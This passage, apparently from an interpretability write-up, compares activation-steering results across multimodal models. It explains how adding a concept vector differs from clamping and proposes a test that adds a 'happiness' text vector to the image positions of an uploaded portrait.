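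These results seem to conflict with those from LLaVA, possibly because the models have different tasks and the experiments tested different kinds of concepts. A model that generates images from text has to turn written concepts into image tokens, so training may encourage it to use similar directions for a concept in text and in images. LLaVA takes images as input but doesn't generate them. Happiness and cleanliness are also qualities that a scene can have in varying degrees, while the LLaVA-Next experiments tried to replace one kind of object with another.

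The experiment also differs from clamping because adding a vector shifts the concept's strength by the same amount in a cheerful scene and a gloomy one, whereas clamping would set it to the same strength in both. Zeng and colleagues also steered the image tokens of pictures that the model was still generating, while Claude 3 Sonnet's image positions hold pictures that a user has supplied. A closer test in UniAR would be to add the text vector for happiness to the positions of an uploaded portrait and ask the model how the person in it feels.
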